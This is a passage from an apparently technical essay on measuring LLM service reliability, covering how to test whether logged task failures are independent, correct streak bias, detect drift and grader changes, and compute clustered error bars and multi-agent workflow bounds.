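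Faults that make answers worse without producing error messages may take much longer to appear on a status page. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the status record for the first episode, has no entry about the misrouting until 9 September, five weeks after it began. A customer who used the status page to separate good periods from bad would have counted all of August as good. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service's uptime and speed can look healthy while changes in hardware, routing or software alter how the model behaves.

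Regular monitoring from outside avoids the selection problem. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, whether or not anyone had complained. It found 37 suspected changes in 29 services (about 15%). When the researchers asked two providers about these changes, both said they couldn't share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. But the method detects shifts in token probabilities, which can leave the success rate unchanged or even improve it.

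To calculate how much a latent state correlates task outcomes, an analyst needs the share of tasks it affects and the failure rates of affected and unaffected tasks. The misrouting report includes the share at two moments but neither failure rate. Waymo published a count of 1,593 stops during the outage but no comparable figure for an ordinary Saturday. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so dividing them by the 7,000 signals crossed would not give a failure rate for dark signals.

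## How to test independence on logged outcomes

An operator's log contains successes as well as failures, so the operator can measure what incident reports leave out. If the log records enough about each task, the operator can also use it to test the independence assumption directly.

### What a log has to hold

For every task, the log should record the start and end times, the user, the session, the position in the session, the type of task, the software version, the server group, the outcome, and who or what judged the outcome. An analyst can use the session and position to check whether failures become more common late in a session, and the start and end times to find tasks that followed a long pause. A random code can replace each user's name and still link that person's tasks.

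The logged software version should cover retrieval systems, tools and refusal policies as well as the model, because *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists them among the places where drift can arise. The log should also include tasks without an outcome, along with the reason the outcome is missing, such as a timeout or a user who left.

### A month of daily failure counts

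Suppose a service handles 1,000 tasks a day for 30 days, and 5% of them fail. If tasks are independent and the failure rate never changes, the daily number of failures has a variance of

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5

The standard deviation is then about 7, so about 95% of days should have between 36 and 64 failures. The operator calculates the variance of the 30 actual counts and gets 190, which is four times as large. To check whether chance could explain this, the operator multiplies the ratio by the number of days minus one:

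chi-square = 29 × 190/47.5 = 116

Under independence, this statistic averages 29 and exceeds 42.6 only 5% of the time. A value of 116 would occur by chance less than once in a billion months.

The excess variance is 190 − 47.5 = 142.5, and its square root is about 12 failures, so the underlying failure rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of about 1.2 percentage points. Setting the design effect, 1 + 999ρ, equal to 4 gives ρ = 0.003. If one task fails, the chance that another task on the same day fails rises from 5% to only 5.3%. This small correlation quadruples the variance because each task shares its day with 999 others.

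Thirty days of data give only a rough estimate of the ratio. If the daily counts are roughly normal and the days are independent, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 2.5 to 7.2, which corresponds to a ρ between 0.0015 and 0.006.

The ratio also doesn't show why the days differ. A failure rate of 5.7% on 22 weekdays and 3.2% on eight weekend days would produce a variance of about 174 without any fault in the service. A weekly change in the mix of tasks could cause that 2.5-point gap, according to the earlier calculation from Anthropic's figures. Correlation between tasks from the same user could also raise the variance. If each user sent 20 tasks within a single day and ρ within users were 0.1, the variance would be about 138 even if all days were alike.

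The operator can account for the mix of task types by comparing each day's count with the number expected from that day's mix. To account for users, the operator can repeatedly move each user's complete set of tasks for a day to a randomly chosen day and see how often the variance reaches 190.

### One test for each departure

Shuffling the log also works for the other tests. The analyst calculates a statistic from the real log, then repeatedly shuffles the log in a way that wouldn't change its probability distribution if the null hypothesis were true, recalculating the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of logs, counting the real one, whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real log's.

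| Departure | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What to shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | Within a task type and period, outcomes don't depend on the user | Estimated ρ | Outcomes across users |
| Order | Every order of a user's outcomes is equally likely | Lag-one correlation or number of runs | Outcomes within each user |
| Drift | Each task type has the same failure rate in both periods | Failures above expectation, added up over task types | Whole days between periods |
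| Latent states | Strangers' outcomes at the same time are unrelated | Correlation between different users in the same short window | The timing of each user's record |

Running four tests at the 5% level gives up to a 20% chance of at least one false alarm. Rejecting independence only when a test's p-value is below 1.25% limits that chance to 5%.

### Clusters

To estimate ρ for users, the analyst takes each outcome and subtracts the average for its task type and period. The analyst then multiplies the two differences for every pair of tasks from the same user, averages the products and divides that average by p(1−p).

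With 20 tasks from each of 500 users, there are 95,000 same-user pairs. Estimates of ρ from shuffled logs, where users make no difference, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.003. The test would almost certainly detect a ρ of 0.1 and would usually detect even a ρ of 0.01.

Shuffling within a task type tests whether users differ on the same kind of work. The error bar for the overall average should use a ρ calculated across all task types together, because one user's tasks can also be similar in type and therefore in difficulty.

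Shuffling single outcomes breaks up sessions as well as users, so a low p-value may come from dependence within sessions alone. If most users have several sessions, the analyst can shuffle whole sessions between users instead. This preserves that dependence and tests whether a user's separate sessions are alike.

### Failures that follow failures

The obvious test for streaks, counting how often a failure directly follows another failure, is biased in short sequences, as Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) prove in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* In their example, someone tosses a fair coin three times and records each toss that directly follows a head. Six of the eight possible sequences contain at least one such toss. The share of heads among the recorded tosses is 0 in three of the six, ½ in one and 1 in two. The average share is therefore 5/12, although each toss has a ½ chance of heads.

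The reason is that each failure uses up one of the sequence's failures. If a user has f failures among n tasks in random order, then f − 1 failures remain among the n − 1 other tasks, so the expected share of failures directly after a failure is

(f − 1)/(n − 1)

If a user has only one failure, the share of that user's tasks right after a failure that also fail can only be zero. For users with 20 independent tasks and a 5% failure rate, this share averages 3.0%, so an analyst who expected 5% would wrongly conclude that failures make further failures less likely. The bias grows with the length of the streak. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%.

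Adding up all the users' counts before dividing makes this bias much smaller but introduces an error in the other direction. Users with high failure rates contribute most of the failures, so failure seems more likely after a previous failure even if each user's tasks are independent. With a ρ of 0.1 between tasks from the same user, the pooled share would be 14.5% instead of 5%.

Shuffling outcomes within each user deals with both problems, because each user keeps the same number of failures in every shuffled log. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (Ritzwoller and Romano, 2019) shows that only permutation tests control the false-alarm rate exactly in this setting. The test statistic can be the lag-one correlation or the number of runs (unbroken stretches of the same outcome). Ten successes followed by ten failures make two runs, while the same 20 outcomes in random order average 11 runs.

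The test needs many users. For one user with 20 tasks, chance alone gives the lag-one correlation a standard deviation of about 0.2, which would hide most real effects. Pooling 500 such users reduces that standard deviation to about 0.01.

A significant result for the whole group can also come from very few people. Miller and Sanjurjo's correction reversed a 1985 study's conclusion that basketball players don't shoot in streaks. Ritzwoller and Romano then tested the study's 26 shooters separately and found strong evidence of streaks for only one, who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. They also concluded that the available shooting experiments were too small to detect a realistic degree of streakiness. An operator who finds streaks should therefore check whether they disappear when a few users are left out.

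Failures can also bunch together because later tasks in a session are harder or have longer contexts. The analyst should subtract the average failure rate at each position before looking for streaks. Any remaining streaks may come from a mistake that persists. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), for example, agents' accuracy per step never recovered after the first error.

### Drift and the cost of looking repeatedly

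To compare two periods, the analyst calculates how many failures each task type would have in the later period if its failure rate had stayed the same. The test statistic is the actual number of failures minus this expected number, summed over all types. A separate comparison of each type's share of tasks shows whether the mix has changed.

Treating tasks as independent in this test can make ordinary variation between days look like drift. Suppose the failure rate rises from 5% in one ten-day period to 6% in the next, with 1,000 tasks a day. If tasks were independent, the increase would be about 3.1 standard errors. With the day-to-day variation from the 30-day example, it is about 1.6, which is not significant. The analyst should therefore shuffle whole days, and compare whole weeks if the mix of tasks changes at weekends.

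Testing again after every new task causes a different problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated continuous monitoring of a language model that grades answers. A standard test at the 5% level, repeated with each new observation, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing changed.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. They can be understood as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each outcome at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis is true. In that case, the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The tester can therefore check the balance after every task and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, without the risk of a false alarm ever exceeding 5%.

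Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, give such a test for a sequence of successes and failures. Its balance is the ratio

R = (probability of the record, averaged over two-state Markov chains) / (highest probability of the record under any constant failure rate)

R grows exponentially if neighbouring outcomes are correlated. With a 5% failure rate and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, R would typically reach 20 within a few hundred tasks.

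Ramdas and colleagues designed the test for Markov chains, but it also detects some sudden changes in the probability of an outcome. In a simulation, the probability of one of the two outcomes rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 trials, and the p-value eventually fell below 10⁻²⁰. Outcomes were independent throughout, but neighbouring outcomes nearly always came from the same half of the record, so they matched more often than randomly chosen pairs.

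For the service in the 30-day example, where neighbouring tasks have a correlation of only 0.003, the test would need about four million tasks, or 11 years of traffic, to detect the problem, which was visible in the daily counts within a month. The test also misses some patterns entirely, such as a system that always alternates between two failures and two successes, because a failure is then equally likely after a failure and after a success.

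No test on a single sequence can detect dependence that comes from a hidden, fixed rate. Tosses of one coin from the drawer described earlier look the same as independent tosses at that coin's rate. An analyst can detect this dependence only by comparing several coins, or several users.

A test that almost never raises a false alarm can be slow to detect a real change. Change-point detectors are faster but raise occasional false alarms. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews detectors that limit how often false alarms occur without assuming a particular distribution. Standard tests of this kind can also raise an alarm when only the mix of tasks has changed, so an operator interested in the system's own performance should run them separately for each task type. *WATCH* (2025) develops related tests that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and are meant to raise an alarm only for more harmful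 ones.

### When the grader changes

If a language model grades the outcomes, an update to that model can look like a change in the product. Li's solution keeps a fixed set of answers with human ratings and has the current grader rescore some of them at regular intervals. The answers and human ratings never change, so a shift in the gap between the human ratings and the grader's scores must come from the grader.

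Li tested this by having the grader score one of 200 fixed answers after every five ordinary ones. When a newer Gemini model replaced the grader, the method identified the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. A conventional detector, tuned to limit false alarms, caught only 8% and 40% of these changes. However, the new grader was more lenient, so the change couldn't have triggered the product monitor, which only looked for falling scores.

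A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores. With the longest of three waiting periods before naming a cause, the method correctly identified the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in all 120 on the second. The method needs enough fixed answers to work. With only 50, scored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated grader changes to the product.

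### Unrelated users who fail together

To look for a latent performance state, the analyst can divide the log into ten-minute windows and calculate the correlation between different users' outcomes in the same window. The analyst then shifts each user's whole record by a random number of days, wrapping anything past the end of the log around to its beginning, and recalculates the correlation for comparison. The shift preserves each user's streaks and usual time of day but breaks any link to other users' outcomes at the same moment.

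Repeating the calculation for each server group helps locate the fault. If strangers' tasks fail together only when they run on the same server group, the fault is probably in that group.

When the relevant condition isn't in the log, an analyst can fit a hidden Markov model. This model assumes that the service is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own failure rate, and that the service moves between them with fixed probabilities. The analyst estimates the failure rates and the probabilities of moving between states from the sequence of outcomes.

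Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fitted such models to the outcomes of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on benchmark questions. Each AI answered the questions in two long conversations, one on reasoning and one on coding. To choose the number of states, the researchers fitted models to the first 70% of each sequence and compared how much probability each fitted model assigned to the outcomes in the last 30%.

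They chose three states for Claude's reasoning tasks, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. But the later outcomes were only about 1.2 times as probable with three states as with one, which is very weak evidence for the extra states. For Claude's coding tasks, one state predicted the later outcomes better, by a factor of about 4.5.

The three-state model's intervals are wider largely because it has more quantities to estimate, although the study presents the extra width as a sign that ignoring dependence leads to overconfidence. The model's 95% interval for success on the next reasoning task was 22 percentage points wide. When the researchers shuffled the same outcomes, which removes any dependence on order, the interval was 23 points wide. On simulated independent data, it was about 15 points wide, compared with less than 3 for a model that assumed independence. A better test is to fit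 the hidden Markov model to the real sequence and to many shuffled versions, then check whether it predicts later outcomes unusually well for the real sequence.

### Probe tasks

Users' tasks change from hour to hour, so a rise in failures may only mean that the tasks have become harder. An operator can rule this out by regularly running a fixed set of tasks with known answers.

For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 answers showed no drift, but the researchers attribute about 20% of the variance to daily and weekly cycles, with a difference of 14 points between the best and worst times.

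That 20% refers to averages of ten answers. Averaging removes most of the randomness of single answers, so the cycles would account for only about 2% of the variance between single answers. This would still imply a ρ several times larger than in the 30-day example.

The evidence for the cycles is not very strong. The analysis distinguished nearly 90 frequencies and found six significant peaks, none at exactly 24 hours. If the 95% threshold applied to each frequency separately, chance alone would produce four or five peaks. In *Agents of Discovery* (2025), GPT-4.1's results on a data-analysis task were fairly stable over five days, although responses were faster at the weekend. Five days is too short a period to rule out a weekly cycle.

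Probes should run at random times, since a fixed schedule can coincide with a regular event such as a nightly update. They should also reach the service the same way users' tasks do, and some should follow a long pause in a session. Tasks that the system sometimes fails make better probes than tasks it always completes, because a small loss of ability is more likely to change their outcomes.

The number of probes determines which faults an operator can detect. Suppose the operator runs ten probes an hour, and 5% normally fail but 20% fail during a fault. A day-long fault would raise expected failures from 12 to 48, which is easy to see. An hour-long fault would be harder to see because it would raise them only from 0.5 to 2. If a fault affects only 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing error did at first, it would affect only about two of the day's 240 probes.

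Much smaller probes can detect that a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that one input token and one output token are enough to detect one additional training step, if the service reveals token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops a method that uses few tokens and works for users who see only the answers. After detecting a change, the operator still has to run tasks with known answers to find out whether the success rate has changed.

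### Findings that fail once turns are dependent

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 chatbot conversations containing 11,639 pairs of user messages and replies. Schessl ran 113 tests of whether measures such as how fast the topic changed were related to labels such as manipulative behaviour by the chatbot. When the tests treated all turns as independent, 65 relationships were significant after a correction for multiple testing. When the tests allowed for dependence between turns, 30 of those 65 (46%) were no longer significant.

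A relationship had to pass two checks to survive. One replaced the number of turns n with an effective number that allows for persistence in both the measure and the label:

n · (1 − rₓ·r_y)/(1 + rₓ·r_y)

Here rₓ and r_y are the lag-one correlations of the measure and the label. With 200 turns, rₓ = 0.8 and r_y = 0.33, the effective number of turns is about 116. A correlation of 0.15 between the measure and the label then has a p-value of 0.11 instead of 0.034.

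For the other check, Schessl repeatedly drew whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculated each relationship. All 65 relationships passed the formula check, so every failure came from this one. Resampling whole conversations also allows for differences between conversations, which the formula leaves out. An operator who corrects only for correlation between neighbouring tasks could miss those differences too.

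A relationship that fails the stricter test may still be real, because that test also misses more real relationships than the ordinary test does. But in conversations set aside for checking, 10 of the 35 relationships that had passed the stricter test appeared again, compared with 2 of the 21 that had passed only the ordinary test.

The conversations came from only four German-speaking users, one of whom contributed 79% of the turns. Without that user, 67.5% of the significant relationships failed in a slightly different version of the analysis. In three public collections of conversations between people, 0% to 5.3% failed. The 46% is therefore not a general correction factor. The study also measured features of conversations rather than task success.

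Schessl also shows that shuffling can understate how many relationships between two persistent series arise by chance. Within single conversations, 1,231 relationships were significant. The estimated number due to chance was about 510 when the labels were shuffled and about 1,004 when they were rotated, which keeps their order but shifts them against the measure. A test of whether failures follow server load should likewise rotate one series instead of shuffling it.

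### The gap between pass^k and repeated multiplication

If the log contains repeated runs of the same tasks, comparing pass^k with the k-th power of the single-run success rate is a quick check for dependence. For two runs, the gap gives the intraclass correlation between runs of the same task:

ρ = (pass² − p²) / (p(1−p))

In the earlier pool of tasks with an average success rate of 80%, pass² is 68% and p² is 64%, so ρ = 0.04/0.16 = 0.25. The analyst can shuffle outcomes across tasks to test whether a gap between pass² and p² could be due to chance.

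If both runs in a pair succeed more often than independence predicts, the gap usually means only that some tasks are harder than others. To find out whether runs also share something else, the analyst can compare runs made close together with runs made far apart. Suppose independence predicts that both runs succeed 64% of the time, but the observed rate is 68% for runs a week apart and 70% for runs a minute apart. If the average success rate is the same in both groups, difficulty explains the four points between 64% and 68%, and the other two suggest a shared condition such as a faulty server.

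Ordinary user traffic is a poor source of repeated runs because people mostly repeat tasks that have failed. Scheduled jobs and probe tasks are better because they run again whatever happened the first time. For agents whose steps are logged, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests also testing whether the next step depends only on the current state or also on the previous state.

### What logged outcomes can't settle

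A test may fail to detect dependence because it had too little data. In the 30-day example, the test would miss a true variance ratio of 1.5 about half the time, and it can't detect a fault that didn't occur that month. An operator should therefore report the largest ρ consistent with the data, as well as whether the test was significant.

Errors in grading can create or hide dependence. In Schessl's study, the language model that labelled each batch of turns could see its five previous labels, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a language model caught every case where an agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of cases where the agent's context had become corrupted. If corruption affects whole sessions, that grader would miss most of the clustered failures. Having people check a random sample of whole sessions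 would reveal these missed failures better than having them check the same number of isolated tasks.

Missing outcomes cause a similar problem, since users may be most likely to leave when the service is worst. Suppose 5% of recorded tasks fail on both an ordinary day and a bad day, but 10% of all tasks on the bad day have no recorded outcome. The true failure rate on the bad day could then be between 4.5% and 14.5%. The analyst can treat "no outcome" as an outcome and run the same tests on it. If missing outcomes cluster by day or server, the recorded failures probably understate the dependence.

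Even with a complete log, we can't always tell whether errors cluster because some sessions are hard or because earlier errors cause later ones, as the comparison with Pólya's urn showed. Ritzwoller and Romano note that finding streaks is equivalent to finding a causal effect only if we assume that no hidden cause affects both the earlier and later outcomes.

An operator can learn more by having the software choose at random, after a failure, whether to continue the session or move the next task to a fresh one. If the next task fails 14.5% of the time in a continued session and 5% of the time in a fresh one, about 150 failed sessions in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison works best for tasks that don't need the earlier conversation, because a fresh session removes useful information along with the mistakes.

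## Estimates that hold without independence

An operator whose log shows dependence between tasks still needs a reliability estimate with an error bar that accounts for it. Much of the work is deciding what to sample before calculating anything.

### Drawing users, sessions and days

If outcomes are similar among tasks from the same user, the operator should draw users at random first and then draw tasks from each of them. To estimate the average over users, the operator can give every user the same chance of being drawn and score ten tasks from each. To estimate the average over tasks, the operator can still score ten tasks per user but draw users with probabilities proportional to how many tasks they have. Someone with 110 tasks is then 11 times as likely to be drawn as someone with ten, but each of that person's tasks is one eleventh as likely to be among the ten scored, so every task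 has the same overall chance of being scored.

Spreading a test over more days helps for the same reason. In the 30-day example, two tasks from the same day had a correlation of 0.003. If the operator can score 30,000 tasks, scoring 1,000 a day for 30 days gives as much information as 7,500 independent tasks, while scoring 500 a day for 60 days gives the equivalent of 12,000. Within each day, the tasks should come from random times and every server group.

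A random sample may include few long or resumed sessions. The operator can test more of them and then weight the results for each type of session by its share of real use. In the earlier example of the idle-session fault, 10% of tasks followed a long pause and 15% of those failed, compared with 5% of the rest. If 200 of 1,000 test tasks follow a pause, the weighted failure rate still averages 6%, and its standard error is about 0.74 points, much the same as for a simple random sample. But the standard error of the failure rate for tasks that follow a pause falls from about 3.6 points to 2.5.

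### More clusters or more tasks per cluster

The best number of tasks per cluster depends on what a new cluster costs. If each new user costs C (to recruit, for example) and each scored task costs c, a budget B pays for B/(C + mc) users with m tasks each. The design-effect formula then gives

variance of the average = p(1−p)/B · (C + mc)(1 − ρ + mρ)/m

which is smallest at

m = √( (C/c) · (1−ρ)/ρ )

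If recruiting a user costs $20, scoring a task costs $1 and ρ = 0.1, the best m is about 13 tasks per user. A budget of $10,000 then buys the equivalent of about 1,790 independent tasks. Scoring one task per user would give only 476, because recruitment would use up nearly all the money, and scoring 100 per user would give about 760. Anything from 6 to 30 tasks per user gives at least 1,500, so the choice doesn't have to be exact.

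If the users are already in a log, C may be close to zero. The formula then gives the smallest possible number of tasks per user.

### Resampling whole clusters

The cluster bootstrap estimates an error bar without a value for ρ. With 500 users, the analyst draws a user at random 500 times, putting each one back, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then takes all the tasks of every user drawn, recalculates the success rate, and repeats the process several thousand times. The error bar spans the middle 95% of these rates. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, provides this method because the standard intervals for a success rate assume independent scores.

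The cluster bootstrap also works when heavy users succeed more often, which the simple design-effect formula can't handle. In the earlier example, 50 heavy users had 110 tasks each and 99% success, and 450 light users had ten tasks each and 90% success. Some resamples contain 60 heavy users and others 40, so the overall rate changes with the mix of users. Even if users within each group are identical, the standard error is about 0.40 points, compared with 0.22 from the ordinary formula. If users have several sessions, the analyst should still resample users, because resampling sessions would separate one person's tasks.

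One bad day often follows another, so resampling single days can understate the standard error. The block bootstrap instead draws stretches of consecutive days and joins them until they are as long as the original log. If the correlation between failure rates is 0.5 for neighbouring days and halves with each further day of separation, resampling single days gives a standard error only 58% as large as it should be, while seven-day blocks give about 90%. Seven-day blocks also preserve the weekly cycle in what people ask for. Longer blocks would capture more of the dependence, but the standard error estimate becomes erratic when there are few blocks, and a 90-day log contains only about 13 separate weeks.

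Users and days usually overlap, because one person appears on many days and each day includes many people. The analyst can then calculate three variances and combine them:

variance = (clustered by user) + (clustered by day) − (clustered by user and day together)

The first term includes every pair of tasks that share a user, and the second includes every pair that share a day. Pairs that share both are counted twice, so the third term subtracts them once. For 10,000 tasks from 500 users over 30 days, with ρ = 0.1 within users, ρ = 0.003 within days and at most one task per user per day, the design effect is 2.9 + 2.0 − 1 = 3.9. The standard error is 0.43 percentage points, compared with 0.37 if the analyst clusters only by user.

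### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap both need a fair number of clusters, because they estimate the variation between clusters from the clusters themselves. If clusters are equal in size and their averages are roughly normally distributed, a nominal 95% interval from the clustered formula contains the true rate only about 85% of the time with five clusters and about 90% with ten. Success rates near 100% make the intervals even less reliable, because most clusters then have no failures.

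Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this by simulation. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual margin of 1.96 standard errors for large samples.) They drew an overall success rate θ between 0 and 1 and a number d that sets how similar the clusters are. They then drew each cluster's success rate from a beta distribution with parameters dθ and d(1−θ), and simulated each question in the cluster as an independent success or failure at that rate. They repeated this for 100 values of θ, with 200 datasets for each value and sample size, and counted how often each kind of interval contained θ.

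In small samples, both ordinary and clustered intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. Even when the questions were independent, ordinary 95% intervals from 100 questions contained it only 92.5% of the time. Of the methods compared on clustered data, only a Bayesian one that modelled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

That method can run on a laptop. The analyst draws 10,000 pairs of θ and d from a prior and calculates the probability of the observed success counts across all clusters under each pair. The calculation uses the beta-binomial distribution, which describes success counts when the underlying rates follow a beta distribution. The analyst then resamples the pairs in proportion to these probabilities and takes the middle 95% of the resampled θ values as the interval.

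The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the data came from the same model that the method fitted. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions for θ, and coverage stayed close to ideal, but these checks kept the same distribution for d. That choice matters for product logs because d determines ρ, which equals 1/(1+d) in this model. The prior for d implies an average ρ of about 0.6 and only about a 1 in 8,100 chance that ρ is 0.1 or less.

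With few users and no failures, the interval can depend heavily on the prior. If five users each complete 20 tasks and all 100 tasks succeed, the clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap both give an interval of zero width. A Bayesian model with independent tasks and a uniform prior gives a 95% interval that starts at 96%. With ρ fixed at 0.1 it starts at about 93%, and with Bowyer and colleagues' prior it starts at about two thirds. Five perfect records are consistent with all of these answers. An operator with so few users needs either more users or a range for ρ from an earlier log. The θ in this model is the average over clusters, so it differs from the average over tasks if heavy users do better.

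### Models with several levels

A generalised linear mixed model extends this idea to several kinds of group at once. In its simplest form for a benchmark, the log-odds that model j answers question i correctly are

log( pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ) ) = aⱼ − bᵢ

where aⱼ is the ability of the language model and bᵢ is the difficulty of the question. The difficulties follow a normal distribution, whose spread the analyst estimates from the data. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report from the US standards agency, applies mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages).

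The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two can have different standard errors. In the earlier pool, half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time. If 1,000 tasks are drawn at random and each is run five times, the standard error is 0.49 points for the success rate on those 1,000 tasks and 0.80 points for the success rate on the whole pool.

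On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy estimates hardly depended on the method, but the intervals did. The usual formula gave intervals for benchmark accuracy that were much too wide, because it included uncertainty from sampling questions at random, although no such sampling had taken place. For generalised accuracy, the usual intervals were valid. Repeated runs made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still, though NIST notes that this last gain depends on additional assumptions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, so a real lead on the test might not carry over to new questions.

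Mixed models also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Some of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies. On the table task, their results varied more between questions but were more consistent when a question was repeated. Someone who runs the same job every day would therefore get longer streaks of success on table questions, despite the equal averages.

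For a product log, the analyst can replace the question effect with effects for the user and the day. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes a similar use in defence testing, where an effect for each day lets the results generalise beyond the few days of the test. But the success rate for a typical user differs from the average across users. If a typical user succeeds 95% of the time and users' log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average is only about 90%, because a user's success rate can fall much further below 95% than it can rise above it. To estimate the average success rate, the analyst has to average over the whole distribution of users.

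*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's framework for such models. The framework nests repeated answers within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains. It uses partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a group with little data towards the estimates for similar groups.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their statistical model gave 95% intervals of 44% to 49% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. Ordinary 95% intervals would be almost identical. Luettgau and colleagues argue that ordinary error bars are much narrower and therefore overconfident, but they compare their 95% intervals with error bars of one standard error. Their model treats questions within a domain as independent, so it can't widen the reasoning interval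 to account for questions that share a passage.

The overall score, however, depends on the method. A simple average over all questions is about 78%, while HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the scores for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues call the simple average an overestimate, which is true only if coding and reasoning should count equally. An operator should weight them by how often users ask for each.

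Their strongest evidence comes from GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with each task run ten times per setting. Most tasks either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which lets success probabilities vary more than a binomial model does, fitted these results better.

Both approaches still assume that outcomes are independent once the model accounts for the listed groups, and that the highest-level groups are independent of each other. If the analyst doesn't include the server as a group, a faulty server pool can make a mixed model's interval too narrow, just as it can with the simplest formula.

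### Workflows of several tasks

If a workflow succeeds only when all of its tasks do, the success rates of the tasks limit how reliable it can be, whatever the dependence between them. For m tasks with success rates p₁ to pₘ:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m−1)) ≤ chance that all succeed ≤ smallest pᵢ

The probability that ten tasks at 99% each all succeed is therefore between 90% and 99%, compared with 90.4% under independence. The lower limit applies if no two failures occur in the same run, so the ten 1% failure rates add up to 10%. The upper limit applies if all ten tasks always fail together. Independence is almost the worst case here, so assuming it can overstate reliability only slightly. But the bounds soon become too wide to be useful as workflows get longer or less reliable. With 100 tasks at 99%, they run from 0% to 99%.

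With backups, by contrast, assuming independence can greatly understate the failure rate. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks and the job succeeds when either one does, independence gives a failure rate of one in 10,000. The true rate could be as high as one in 100 if both agents fail on the same tasks.

These bounds require each task's success rate inside the workflow, including runs where an earlier task has failed. An operator can instead measure each task's success rate only in runs where all the earlier tasks succeeded. Multiplying those rates gives the workflow's exact success rate without assuming independence, because each rate is already conditional on the earlier tasks succeeding.

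In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how strongly two agents' failures are related. In each of 18,000 retail and financial jobs, one agent handed its work to another, and fixed code scored both agents. The first agent always used Mistral Small 24B, an open-weight model, and the second used one of three models.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | Correlation |
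|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 0.92 |
| Ministral 8B (same company) | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 0.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B (other company) | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 0.82 |

When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the jobs where either did. Using different models reduced the dependence significantly, but most of it remained, and whether the models came from the same company made no consistent difference. Some of the dependence may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second one's work harder. But dependence was also strong between agents that never saw each other's output, so much of it probably comes from jobs that are hard for any model.

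Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that multiplying reliabilities gives false reassurance. The table shows that this is true of backups, but for the chain they tested, multiplying underestimates reliability. The two agents, using the same model, both succeeded in 59.7% of jobs, compared with 38.1% under independence.

They also derive a lower bound on the chance of complete success for workflows that nobody has run from end to end. The analyst measures how often each agent succeeds, how often each pair succeeds on the same job, and possibly how often each group of three does. The analyst then gives each rate a confidence interval, wide enough that all the intervals together have a 95% probability of containing the true rates. A linear program finds the lowest chance of complete success among all joint distributions of the outcomes that fit these intervals.

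For four agents and 717 jobs, the bound was 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when groups of three were added. All four agents had worked on every job, so their joint success rate could be measured directly, and it was 53.3%. A standard 95% lower bound on that rate would have been about 50%, so running the whole workflow is better whenever it's possible.

The linear program allows any dependence between agents but assumes that jobs are independent. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked that assumption by looking for correlation between jobs up to ten places apart, and found design effects of at most 1.15. But the jobs were computer-generated and the whole experiment ran in about four hours, so the check can't show how much real traffic would vary between users or days.

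### When more data makes a fitted model worse

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that replacing wide bounds with an error bar bootstrapped from a fitted model of the dependence can miss the true value more often as the sample grows. In their example, each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. A common model, the Gaussian copula, then implies that all three succeed together 39.2% of the time, but another distribution with the same rates for single agents and pairs gives 33.0%.

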